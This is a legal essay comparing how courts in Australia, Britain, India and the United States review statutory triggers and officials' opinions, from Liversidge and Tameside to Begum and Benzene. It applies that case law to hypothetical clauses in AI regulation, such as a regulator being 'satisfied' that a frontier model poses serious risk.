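Australia's Migration Act once let a minister "declare" that another country gave asylum seekers effective procedures and protection, and met relevant human rights standards. Officers could then send asylum seekers there. The minister made a declaration about Malaysia in July 2011. The section used neither "if", which would have suggested an objective test, nor "satisfied", which would have suggested that the minister's judgement was enough. It could easily have meant that the minister could declare whatever he honestly believed.

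In *Plaintiff M70/2011 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2011), a majority of the High Court of Australia held the minister's declaration about Malaysia invalid. A country qualified only if international law or its own law bound it to provide the procedures and protection. Malaysia had not joined the Refugees Convention, its domestic law did not recognise refugees, and its agreement with Australia stated that it was not legally binding. According to Mondaq's *The High Court's refugee swap decision* (2011), five judges held that the statutory criteria had to be met in fact before the minister could make a declaration. The Chief Justice also found the declaration invalid, but he thought the power depended on whether the minister was satisfied that the criteria were met.

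This disagreement mattered less than it might have, because judges decide what a statute means under either kind of trigger. If a minister misreads the statute and is satisfied of the wrong thing, the condition has not been met. The majority's reading also made the criteria much easier for a court to check, because the judges could rely on treaties, the agreement and facts that both sides accepted. They expressed no view on how Malaysia treated refugees in practice.

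An AI law might let a regulator declare that a foreign country "provides effective oversight of frontier models", so that a model tested there needs no second test at home. The regulator might rely on voluntary promises from that country's developers. After *M70*, an Australian court could hold that only binding rules count, and strike down the declaration without deciding whether the promises were working. A court might instead confine *M70* to refugee law, a possibility the article on Mondaq raised soon after the judgment. Justice Katzmann thought *M70* did not help Makarov, because the section about citizenship mentioned the minister's state of mind and the section about Malaysia did not.

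### Evaluative words with no mention of an opinion

Courts have left other phrases like "in need" to officials. A company proposed an open-cut coal mine in Australia's Hunter Valley. Federal law required approval for a project likely to have a "significant impact" on protected species and habitats, and it required the minister to decide whether a proposed project was likely to have one. An official decided that the mine was not. She found, among other things, that burning all of its coal would add the equivalent of 0.04% of annual global greenhouse gas emissions. Local opponents argued that the court should decide, as a question of fact, whether the impact was significant.

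In *Anvil Hill Project Watch Association Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2008), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against the association. They held that Parliament had left it to the minister to decide whether a prohibition applied to a project, even though the law did not refer to his opinion or satisfaction. One reason was that he could use information and public comments that might not be admissible as evidence in court. Another was that other parts of the law attached consequences to his decision rather than to the impact itself. For example, once he had decided that a prohibition did not apply, a company was exempt from it. The process was also meant to be a quick first sorting of projects, and a full hearing about each one would have defeated that purpose.

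The Supreme Court of Queensland reached the opposite result in *Inkerman Station Pty Ltd v Allen* (2017). A minister could let the holder of a cattle-grazing lease use the land for something else, in this case low-impact ecotourism, "only if" the new use complemented grazing and did not interfere with it. The judge held that this condition was an objective jurisdictional fact. Whether tourists interfere with cattle is a matter of degree, and he accepted that this favoured leaving the question to the minister. But other sections of the same act used phrases such as "in the Minister's opinion", and this one did not. The minister also had a separate discretion to refuse a use that met the condition.

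This last point probably explains most of the difference between the two cases. The minister's whole task in *Anvil Hill* was to answer the question, whereas in *Inkerman* the answer limited a different power. An official with the final word on such a limit can enlarge the power by misjudging the limit. Courts are more willing to leave a question to the regulator when its language is evaluative, but they may still decide it themselves, as the judge did with "offensive" in *Enfield*.

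Courts have good reasons to leave some of these questions to a regulator. Where reasonable people can disagree, a judge who disagrees with the regulator may only be replacing one defensible answer with another. The regulator may also have specialist staff and may have compared many similar cases. Companies and the public need an answer they can rely on, which they would not have if every classification could be reargued with new evidence.

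Even when the court makes the final decision, the regulator's view may carry weight. The High Court of Australia said in *Enfield* that how much weight it deserves depends on the regulator's field, how its members are chosen, the material it uses and how well it explains its reasoning. A judge who is unsure about a fact may, but need not, rely on the regulator's finding.

### Three hard phrases in AI law

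The EU's AI Act defines **"high-impact capabilities"** as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that has them counts as a systemic-risk model, and the definition does not refer to anybody's opinion. A model also counts if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under the reasoning in *Inkerman*, this contrast suggests that the first test is objective. But a judge would still have to choose which abilities to compare and how close counts as a match, and the act leaves those questions to technical evaluation. The EU courts, which would decide the point, also tend to give the Commission wide discretion in complex technical assessments.

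In the phrase "capable of materially assisting a mass-casualty attack", a drafter can define "mass-casualty" with a number, as California did in its definition of catastrophic risk. What a model is capable of is a question of fact, though it is hard to prove. Most of the judgement lies in "materially", because someone has to decide how much the model must add to what an attacker could learn from textbooks and a search engine.

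A court could decide this after hearing experts, as the judge in *Enfield* did about smells. It would be more likely to do so if the phrase limited a power to ban a model, where a mistake would be very expensive for the developer. If the law instead required a regulator to assess every new model and publish a classification, the case would look more like *Anvil Hill*. And if the law put the duty directly on developers and left a court to fine those who broke it, the judge might have no regulator's decision to defer to.

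**"State of the art"** can mean the best that exists or the standard that leading developers have generally reached. A court would choose between these meanings, since that is a question about the statute. Applying the first meaning could still take judgement. If one model leads at coding, another at biology and a third at mathematics, somebody has to decide how much each subject counts before measurements can settle which model is the state of the art. The answer also changes quickly. A model that qualifies in March may not qualify in September, so a judge hearing the case a year later would need to know which date to use.

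## How courts in Britain, Australia and India review a regulator's opinion

Once a court has decided that a power depends on an official's opinion, it must also decide what standard that opinion has to meet. In 1941 Britain's highest court required little more than honesty. Courts in Britain, Australia and India have since demanded more, though they remain cautious in national security cases.

### A wartime detention order

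In May 1940 the British Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, ordered the detention of Robert Liversidge. Regulation 18B allowed the Home Secretary to detain people without trial if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that they had hostile associations and that it was therefore necessary to control them. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked what the reasonable cause was. The detention order only repeated the words of the regulation.

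In *Liversidge v Anderson* (House of Lords, 1941), four of the five judges held that the Home Secretary did not have to give his grounds for detaining Liversidge. Viscount Maugham accepted that the words "reasonable cause to believe" would normally require reasonable cause to exist, but he thought that here they required only that the Home Secretary believed he had it. As The Spectator (1941) reported that week, good faith and an honest belief were enough.

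Maugham reasoned that only the government could decide whether it was "necessary" to control someone, so only the government could judge the facts behind that decision. He added that the Home Secretary could act on hearsay without hearing the person concerned, and would often rely on information too confidential to produce in court.

Lord Atkin dissented, insisting that "amid the clash of arms, the laws are not silent", as quoted in Australian Book Review. He pointed out that a rule for a man who has a broken ankle is different from a rule for a man who thinks he has one. The drafting history supported him. According to *Liversidge v. Anderson in Retrospect*, the original regulation let the Home Secretary detain people if he was "satisfied", but the government had since replaced that wording. The new regulation still used "satisfied" in a paragraph about hostile organisations, so its drafters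 evidently knew the difference.

Maugham's first argument was weak, because a court could check whether a man had hostile associations and still let the Home Secretary decide whether to detain him. The argument about confidential information was stronger, and judges still use versions of it.

The majority's reading did not spread far. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the Controller of Textiles could cancel a dealer's licence if he had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the dealer was unfit to continue. In 1950 the Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from Ceylon, held in *Nakkuda Ali v M F De S Jayaratne* that reasonable grounds had to exist and that the Controller had to know of them. It treated *Liversidge* as a decision about one wartime regulation. The dealer still lost, because the order he wanted was available only against officials acting like judges, and the Controller was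 not. The court applied the same reasoning in a companion appeal, *M. F. de S. Jayaratne v Mohamed Miya* (1950). British judges largely removed that obstacle in *Ridge v Baldwin* (1963), a case about a dismissed chief constable.

The House of Lords finally rejected *Liversidge* in *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte Rossminster* (1980). Tax officers investigating a suspected fraud had raided several premises and taken large quantities of papers, under a statute that let an officer seize anything he had "reasonable cause to believe" might be needed as evidence. The judges held that a court could examine whether that cause existed, and Lord Diplock called the *Liversidge* majority "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong". But Rossminster had not proved that the officers lacked reasonable cause. This was hard to prove without knowing their grounds, which the tax authority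 did not yet have to reveal because doing so might have damaged the investigation.

### Tameside and the duty of inquiry

These cases were about "reasonable cause" and "reasonable grounds". The word "satisfied" looks harder to challenge. Under section 68 of the Education Act 1944, if the Secretary of State was "satisfied" that a local education authority was acting, or proposing to act, "unreasonably", he could give it whatever directions appeared to him expedient.

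The Labour council in Tameside, near Manchester, planned to make all its secondary schools comprehensive, meaning open to pupils of any ability, from September 1976, and the Education Secretary approved the plan. In May 1976 the Conservatives won control of the council after campaigning to keep its five grammar schools, which selected pupils by ability. They decided to postpone converting those schools. About 3,000 children already had school places for September, and the new council offered to honour them all. It proposed to select pupils for only 240 places at two grammar schools, using reports, records and interviews.

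The Education Secretary, Fred Mulley, thought it was too late to change plans. On 11 June he declared himself satisfied that the council was proposing to act unreasonably, and directed it to carry out the old plan. The council refused. The House of Lords held in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC* (1976) that his direction was unlawful.

The Law Lords first considered what Mulley had to be satisfied about, which was that the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock explained that "unreasonably" had a special legal meaning, covering only conduct that no sensible authority, aware of its responsibilities, would adopt. It was not enough that Mulley preferred comprehensive schools or thought the council had chosen badly. Lord Wilberforce concluded that Mulley had misunderstood what a newly elected council could reasonably do. Any change of policy causes some disruption,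 and the people who voted for this change had presumably accepted that.

The judges then examined the facts Mulley had relied on. Wilberforce accepted that only the minister could evaluate them. But if a judgement depends on facts, he said, a court must ask whether those facts exist, whether the minister took them into account, and whether the minister relied on others he should have ignored. Mulley's department had pointed to 653 staff appointments, building contracts and preparations for new courses. Wilberforce described these points as "completely exploded" by the council's evidence.

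That left the selection of pupils for 240 places. One expert said this would take twelve weeks of term, while another said a panel of 20 teachers could do it in a week. Several teaching unions were refusing to help, which might have been a good reason to doubt the council's plan, but Mulley did not rely on it in his decision letter. He did not claim there that selection was impossible, only that its "educational validity" was doubtful. The judges held that this doubt could not support a finding that no sensible council would try.

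Courts still use Diplock's formulation of the legal test, under which the minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer it. Lawyers call this the *Tameside duty*, and *The 1976 Tameside power shift that changed UK public law forever* (Tameside Correspondent, 2026) describes its continuing influence on cases fifty years later. Mulley told Parliament that he accepted the ruling without reservation (Hansard, 1976).

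Later courts have kept the duty within limits. In *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court in London held that a public body decides for itself how to inquire and how far to go. A judge should intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. A regulator would probably break the duty if it condemned an AI model without asking the developer for its test results, but probably not if it merely chose between two respectable methods of testing. The duty also covers a decision to do nothing, so a regulator could break it by clearing a model it had hardly examined.

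*Tameside* may help AI developers less than its reputation suggests. Mulley was overruling an elected council that had its own statutory powers, and he had to find that it had behaved in a way no sensible council would. A regulator that only has to be satisfied that a model "poses a serious risk" has a much easier finding to defend.

### Circumstances that must exist

India's Companies Act 1956 let the central government order an investigation of a company if "in the opinion of the Central Government" there were "circumstances suggesting" fraud or certain other misconduct. Officials ordered an investigation of Barium Chemicals, a new company whose factory had run into trouble. They told the court they did so because the company had planned badly, suffered long delays and lost a large part of its capital, its share price had fallen, and several eminent directors had resigned.

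In *Barium Chemicals Ltd v Company Law Board* (1966), the Supreme Court of India quashed the order by three votes to two. The majority held that judges could not replace the government's opinion with their own, but that the circumstances behind it had to exist and be capable of suggesting the kind of misconduct named in the act. The facts the officials gave were real, but they suggested incompetence rather than fraud.

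The dissenting judges would have given the government more discretion, because the order only began an investigation and an official who already had good evidence of fraud would hardly need one. This objection is serious. If an AI law let a regulator inspect a developer when "in its opinion there are circumstances suggesting" a serious risk, a strict reading could prevent an inspection until the regulator had found evidence of that risk. The majority answered that an investigation damages a company's reputation, so the government needs some relevant basis for starting one. The word "suggesting" also sets an undemanding standard. A sharp rise in a model's scores on tests of dangerous biology would probably meet it, while a fall in the developer's share price would not.

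Indian courts have sometimes applied a less demanding test. In a preventive-detention judgment published by Indian Kanoon, the court refused to consider whether the government had enough material or whether its grounds were reasonable, because the law required the government, not the court, to be satisfied.

### The Australian tests

Australia's High Court found a way to review officials' opinions without claiming to replace them. During the Second World War, regulations froze wages, and an industrial authority could raise them only if "satisfied" that the existing rates were anomalous. A colliery company challenged a pay rise for miners. In *R v Connell; Ex parte Hetton Bellbird Collieries Ltd* (1944), Chief Justice Latham held that the opinion a statute requires must be one that a reasonable person who correctly understood the law could form. If an official's opinion is based on a misreading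 of the law, the official is treated as having formed no opinion.

In *Buck v Bavone* (1976), a mainly constitutional dispute about South Australia's control of the potato trade, Justice Gibbs explained why some opinions are much easier to challenge than others. An authority that must be "satisfied" of something has to act in good faith, understand the law, consider what the statute requires and reach a conclusion that a reasonable authority could reach. But where the subject is one of "opinion or policy or taste", it may be very hard to prove that the authority breached any of these requirements. A developer could therefore expect to challenge a regulator's opinion that a model can write working malware more easily than its opinion that releasing the model is contrary to the public interest.

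Australia's High Court applied a strict standard for irrationality in *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZMDS* (2010). A man from Pakistan applied for protection, saying he was gay and feared persecution. The law required a visa only if the decision-maker was "satisfied" that he met the criteria. A tribunal did not believe that he was gay, partly because he had gone back to Pakistan for a visit and had not claimed asylum on a trip to Britain. Three of the five judges upheld the decision, while the other two thought the tribunal's reasoning too poor for it to stand. Justices Crennan and Bell, in the majority, said that a finding is not irrational if logical people could disagree about it on the same evidence.

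*Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v Li* (2013) concerned how an official uses a power, not the opinion that triggers it. Ms Li, a cook, asked a tribunal to adjourn its review of her visa refusal while another body corrected errors in an assessment of her skills. The tribunal could choose to adjourn but refused, saying that she had had enough opportunities. The High Court held the refusal to adjourn unreasonable because it lacked an "evident and intelligible justification". The decision would help a developer whose model met a judgement trigger but who objected to what the regulator did next, such as demanding a test within two days when nothing was urgent.

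### A drilling plan and a water licence

Santos appealed against the ruling that the regulator had approved its drilling plan on too little information. Mr Tipakalippa won again in December 2022, but for a different reason. Santos had to consult anyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the drilling might affect, and it argued that "interests" had a narrow meaning. As AUSPUBLAW explains, the appeal judges held that the word included the traditional owners' cultural and spiritual connection to the sea around the Tiwi Islands. Because the regulator had accepted Santos's misreading of the law, it could not have been lawfully satisfied that the plan met the legal requirements, however carefully it had read the plan.

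The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a developer's safety report treats "serious risk" as covering only deliberate misuse and does not discuss accidents. If the law covers both and the regulator relies on that report to clear the model, the clearance is open to challenge.

In *Mpwerempwer Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v Minister for Territory Families and Urban Housing* (August 2026), the High Court of Australia had to decide whether a minister had formed an opinion at all. The case concerned a 30-year licence for a company called Fortune to pump up to 40 billion litres of groundwater a year at Singleton Station, a cattle property in the Northern Territory. A licence could last more than ten years only if the decision-maker was "satisfied that special circumstances justify the longer period".

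Under an earlier version of the law, the environment minister's opinion about special circumstances was enough, and she had given one. After a change in September 2021, whoever was deciding on the licence had to decide whether special circumstances existed. Several groups had asked for a review of the original decision, and another minister handled it as the environment minister's delegate. On a Friday afternoon, officials sent the delegate more than 1,660 pages of briefing but did not mention that she had to decide whether special circumstances existed. She granted the licence on the following Monday. In her reasons, she adopted the conclusions of a review panel, which had said only that more than ten years was "appropriate" for such a large project.

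All seven judges held that she had never formed the required opinion. The corporation representing the native title holders had argued that a court could look only at her written reasons. The judges disagreed, and also considered the briefing, the panel's report and the timing of the change in the law. The corporation had to prove that she probably had not formed the opinion. Her silence on the point was not enough to prove this, because an official may leave out something too minor to mention. But a condition on her power to grant the licence was not minor, and nothing else suggested that she had considered it.

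Justice Edelman would have gone further. He held that, because this law required published reasons, the minister's satisfaction had to appear in them, expressly or by implication. Her lawyer had suggested that she could have testified about what she was thinking, but Edelman thought it irrational to uphold a decision on the basis of private thoughts when the public reasons suggested otherwise. If a regulator's staff had discussed a model's risks at length and then published two vague paragraphs, the other judges would let a court consider evidence of those discussions. Edelman's view would be stricter.

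The corporation also won its argument that the process was unfair. A new condition required Fortune to arrange the study of how its own pumping would affect Aboriginal cultural values. Officials gave Fortune two days to comment on the condition but did not show it to the corporation. The judges held that the corporation could not have expected Fortune to be given that job and should have had a chance to object. They rejected the corporation's argument that the minister had paid too little attention to those values. The statute required her to take a water plan into account, and the judges left it to her to decide how.

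### A working list of defects

In *Avon Downs Pty Ltd v Federal Commissioner of Taxation* (1949), which the court quoted in *Mpwerempwer*, Justice Dixon gave an early list of the errors an official might make. He added that an official cannot avoid review by giving no reasons. If the result looks unreasonable on the assumption that the official did everything properly, a court may infer an error without identifying exactly what it was. The table combines the errors he listed with those from the other cases.

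| Defect | Where it arose | How it might arise with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The official never formed the required opinion | *Mpwerempwer* | The regulator adopts a consultant's report that never considers whether the risk is "serious" |
| The official asked the wrong legal question | *Tameside*; *Hetton Bellbird*; the Santos appeal | The regulator asks whether the model is more capable than its rivals, when the law asks about danger |
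| The facts did not support the opinion, or the official did not make reasonable inquiries | *Barium Chemicals*; *Tameside* | The regulator relies on a news report and does not ask for test results |
| The reasoning was irrational | Argued without success in *SZMDS* | The regulator treats a model's failure on a test as proof that it has the ability tested |
| The official used the power for an improper purpose | Discussed in *Tameside* | The regulator uses a safety power to protect a domestic competitor |
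| The procedure was unfair | *Mpwerempwer* | The regulator relies on a secret test that the developer had no chance to answer |

One mistake may produce more than one defect in a decision. In *Board of Trustees of Maradana Mosque v. Minister of Education* (1966), a minister in Ceylon had taken over the management of a school. The Privy Council held that he should have considered how the school was being run at the time, not how it had been run in the past, and that he should have first heard its owners, who could have told him what had changed. An AI regulator could make both mistakes if it acted on old tests of a model without hearing from the developer, who had since corrected the model.

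A developer will usually find it easiest to prove that the regulator asked the wrong question or followed an unfair procedure, since the evidence is in the regulator's own letters and reports. Irrationality is much harder to prove, because after *SZMDS* a developer that brings one respected expert to contradict another has probably shown only that reasonable people disagree.

### Where judges defer more

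The same defects are harder to prove when the opinion concerns national security. Shamima Begum left London for Syria at 15 and joined the Islamic State group. In 2019 the Home Secretary removed her British citizenship, using a power that applies if he "is satisfied that deprivation is conducive to the public good". She appealed to a special tribunal that can examine secret evidence.

The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Begum in *R (Begum) v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2021). Lord Reed held that even on a full appeal, the Commission could not substitute its own view of the risk to national security for the Home Secretary's. Parliament had given that assessment to the Home Secretary, who had expert advice and was answerable to Parliament. The Commission could still ask whether he had misread the law, made findings without evidence, considered the wrong things or reached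 a view that no reasonable minister could hold.

David Allen Green (2021), in *In this country amid the clash of arms*, called the decision illiberal and compared it to *Liversidge*. The comparison is fair on tone but less so on law. The *Liversidge* majority required only good faith, whereas every item on Lord Reed's list is a defect that a court can look for. In practice the difference may be small, because a minister with secret intelligence will usually have some evidence.

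*Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) is closer to an AI developer's position because it concerned the designation of a named person. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Foreign Secretary froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman with links to the oligarch Roman Abramovich. The law required the Foreign Secretary to have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that Shvidler was an "involved person" and to consider designation appropriate. Shvidler's main argument was about *proportionality*, meaning whether a measure does enough good to justify the harm to a person's rights.

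The Supreme Court dismissed his appeal by four to one. The majority accepted that judges must decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, but gave the government wide latitude to judge what would put pressure on Russia. Sanctions work through their combined effect, so the government did not have to show that freezing one man's assets would change anything. Lord Leggatt dissented because he thought the majority had deferred too readily and the government's account of what this designation would achieve was too thin to justify such a severe restriction on a citizen who had done nothing unlawful.

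Leggatt's objection matters for any power to designate individuals. If a court asks only whether a whole programme is useful, almost any single designation will pass, because each one contributes a little. A regulator could use the same reasoning to restrict a developer's model, arguing that the restriction is a small but useful part of a wider effort to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

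### Is frontier AI a national security matter?

A government could reasonably defend the deference shown in *Begum*. The worst harms legislators have in mind include attacks using biological weapons and attacks on power grids. Their likelihood depends partly on who is planning them, which only intelligence agencies may know. The regulator must also make a prediction about a new kind of system that has no track record. If the regulator waits for proof and is wrong, many people could die, whereas a developer facing a false alarm mostly loses time and money. On this view, someone answerable to voters should decide how much risk the country takes.

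One argument for treating AI as ordinary safety regulation is that most of what a regulator knows about a model comes from the developer or from repeatable tests. The developer can see the results, answer them and call its own experts. Maugham's worry about informants and secret reports hardly applies to a test of whether a model can find flaws in software. Courts already review decisions about medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, where mistakes can also kill many people, and they give weight to the regulator's scientific judgement when they do. The argument from accountability is also weaker when an independent technical regulator that voters cannot remove makes the decision.

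The national security label also poses a practical danger. Almost any powerful general-purpose technology could help an attacker. If courts gave the regulator special deference because of that possibility alone, they would defer in nearly every case, including a routine dispute about the quality of a developer's paperwork.

A court would do better to look at each finding separately. Whether a model can give useful help with a pathogen is a technical question, and a judge can check how the regulator answered it in much the same way as in *Tameside*. Whether a hostile group is trying to get that help is a question about intelligence, on which *Begum* is the closer guide. How much risk is acceptable is mostly a policy choice. A phrase like "serious risk" combines all three questions, and a regulator could use the secrecy of one answer to protect weak answers to the others. A drafter can reduce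 that danger by requiring separate written findings. For the secret part, the law can provide a closed hearing with *special advocates*, government-cleared lawyers who see the material and argue for the excluded party. This protection is imperfect because special advocates generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with that party. The restriction could especially harm an AI developer, whose engineers may be the only people able to spot a technical mistake.

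## How United States courts review an agency's judgement

United States federal courts review an agency's judgement under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which requires them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Suppose Congress enacted Clause B, under which a developer must commission an independent test before release if the regulator "is satisfied that the model poses a serious risk to public safety". A developer who disagreed with the regulator would normally have to show that the decision was arbitrary or that the regulator had misread the law. How hard that is depends on how much of the decision Congress left to the regulator.

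### The default test

The usual definition of "arbitrary and capricious" comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrew the requirement because it expected carmakers to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Court held the withdrawal arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Its decision is arbitrary if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooks an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion.

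The judge normally looks only at the material the agency had and the reasons it gave at the time. If a regulator acted under Clause B because of a single benchmark score, its lawyers could not defend the decision with better tests run afterwards. The developer could not introduce new tests either, though it could if it were disputing an objective threshold.

Some laws require "substantial evidence" instead, and the APA applies that standard to decisions made after a formal, trial-like hearing. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, which is less than a judge would need to be personally convinced. Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1984 that the two standards require the same factual support. The choice between them would probably matter little under Clause B.

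Courts defer most to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), nuclear regulators had assumed that buried waste would release no radiation after its repository was sealed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A regulator predicting what a new AI model could help an attacker do would claim the same deference, with some justification, but would still have to explain its reasoning. In 2016 a district court applied the ordinary test and overturned a federal council's designation of the insurer MetLife as a potential threat to financial stability, although that designation was also a prediction.

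### Decisions that courts leave alone

The APA does not allow review of action that is "committed to agency discretion by law". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Webster v. Doe* (1988) shows how the wording of a trigger can rule out review. The CIA director could dismiss an employee "whenever he shall deem such termination necessary or advisable" in the country's interests. According to Judge Edwards in *Doe v. Casey*, an earlier ruling in the same dispute, the agency dismissed an undercover employee after he told it that he was gay.

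The Supreme Court held that the APA gave the dismissed employee no way to challenge the director's assessment. The condition for dismissal was that the director deemed it advisable, not that it was advisable, and a judge could hardly test the director's view without cross-examining him. The Court also relied on the director's wide responsibility for protecting intelligence. The O'Connor Institute's *Webster v. Doe* notes that the employee could still argue that the dismissal violated his constitutional rights.

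Clause B is much easier to review because the regulator must be satisfied of something specific. A judge can compare the regulator's reasons with the words "serious risk to public safety". If a drafter replaced those words with "whenever the regulator deems a test advisable in the national interest", a court would have almost nothing to compare the reasons with, more because "advisable in the national interest" is vague than because of the word "deems".

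A developer's rivals, or worried members of the public, would have more trouble challenging a regulator that did nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs for lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, partly because an agency has limited staff and must choose its cases. A regulator that never examined a dangerous model under Clause B could make a similar argument, unless Congress had also set a deadline for assessments that a court could enforce.

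### Presidential findings

Long before the APA, the Supreme Court let the President decide whether a statute's factual condition was met, even though the statute did not mention his opinion. During the War of 1812, Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, failed to report when President Madison called out the militia. A court martial fined him $96, and a deputy marshal seized his goods to collect it. Mott sued, arguing among other things that nobody had alleged the President had found an invasion or an imminent danger of one.

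The act of 1795 at issue in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) let the President call out the militia "whenever the United States shall be invaded or be in imminent danger of invasion". It expressly left only the number of men to his judgement, so the trigger itself looks objective. Justice Story nevertheless held that the President's decision that the danger existed was "conclusive upon all other persons", because a militia would be of little use against an invasion if each soldier could demand proof of it before obeying.

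*Martin* became important again in 2025, when President Trump took control of National Guard troops after protests against immigration enforcement. He relied on a statute that applies when a President cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), which concerned 4,000 troops in Los Angeles, the Ninth Circuit judges said that on the text alone they might have reviewed this condition like other facts that limit executive power, but they thought *Martin* obliged them to be far more deferential. They still rejected the government's claim that courts had no role. The President needed a "colorable assessment of the facts and law" within a range of honest judgement, meaning a plausible view held in good faith. The judges found that he met this standard, based on evidence that protesters had thrown concrete at officers and tried to ram a garage with rubbish containers.

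A later opinion in *Newsom v. Trump* criticised the panel for mostly deferring to the President on whether his own actions were legal. The criticism has merit because the panel deferred on "law" as well as facts, and almost any government could find a colourable legal argument.

In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), which involved about 300 troops called up for Chicago, the U.S. Supreme Court majority instead focused on what the statute's words meant. It concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the military, not civilian officers, so the President could call up the troops only if he had legal authority to use the military to enforce the law and was unable to enforce it even with the military. At that early stage, the government had not identified such authority. The Court refused to let the deployment go ahead and expressly left open whether judges can review the President's findings. Justice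 Kavanaugh agreed with the result because the President had not considered whether the military could do the job and so did not appear to have made the required finding. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought *Martin* suggested that courts must accept the President's determination.

The travel-ban case, *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), also concerned a presidential finding. Immigration law allows the President to suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he "finds" that their entry "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States". After a worldwide review of how well governments shared information about travellers, President Trump restricted entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The challengers argued that his reasons did not support the finding. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the statute "exudes deference to the President in every clause"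 and that the President had plainly made the required finding. The Court doubted that he had to explain the finding in enough detail for a court to examine it, but said that his twelve-page proclamation would have been enough anyway.

An ordinary AI regulator could rely on these cases less than a President can. The APA does not cover the President, and the cases involved military force or the border, where courts have long been cautious. A drafter who wanted courts to stay out could change Clause B to "if the President finds that release would be detrimental to national security". Judges might then ask little more than whether he had made the finding and understood the law. If the clause instead required an agency to be satisfied of a risk to public safety, judges would expect evidence and reasons. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk raised the question of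 where a government department's security decision falls between these two positions.

### Acting before the science is certain

Environmental law is a better comparison for Clause B, because agencies there have to decide whether something is dangerous before anyone can prove it. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let it regulate a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and manufacturers argued that "will" required proof of harm. Studies showed that lead was poisonous and that people absorbed some of it from the air, but people also took in lead from food and water, so nobody could isolate the harm from petrol.

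In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order 5–4. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a danger is a risk of harm, and that a regulator who has to wait for the harm cannot prevent it. EPA could draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and suspected relationships, provided that it explained them. It could also weigh how likely a harm was against how bad it would be. On Wright's approach, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths could count as a danger even though the deaths will probably never happen, because it amounts to 100 expected deaths, the same as a 50% chance of 200 deaths.

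The judges also disagreed about their own role. Chief Judge Bazelon thought that judges without technical training should focus on whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Judge Leventhal replied that Congress had asked judges to review the substance, so they had to learn enough to do it. Wright, writing for the majority, went through the studies at length but insisted that the court was looking for a rational basis, not choosing the best theory. A judge reviewing a decision about an AI model would face the same choice, and the science would be less settled.

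Four years later, the Supreme Court limited precautionary regulation in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the *Benzene* case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia at high doses, from ten parts per million to one in workplace air. The agency's policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless proven otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could afford.

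Five justices voted to strike down the new limit but did not agree on the reason. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, said that a workplace could be "safe" without being free of risk, so the agency had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk before it could tighten the limit. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, he wrote, clearly could not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. The agency did not need an exact figure and could use cautious assumptions that had reputable scientific support, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

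*Ethyl* and *Benzene* can be reconciled: a regulator may act on uncertain evidence of a risk, but not on uncertainty alone. Under Clause B, the regulator could act on tests in which a model helped novices plan most of the steps towards a pathogen, even if nobody had used a model to make one. It could not argue that, because nobody knows what level of capability is safe, every frontier model poses a serious risk. The agency reasoned this way about benzene. Even under the looser wording "may pose", the regulator would need to find that the possible risk was serious.

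In 1977 Congress wrote a standard close to the one in *Ethyl* into the Clean Air Act. Under section 202(a), the EPA administrator must set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that "in his judgment" contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2003 EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases under this section. It argued that it lacked the power to do so, and that regulating would be unwise even if it had the power, because other policies were better and regulation might weaken the President's position in negotiations with developing countries.

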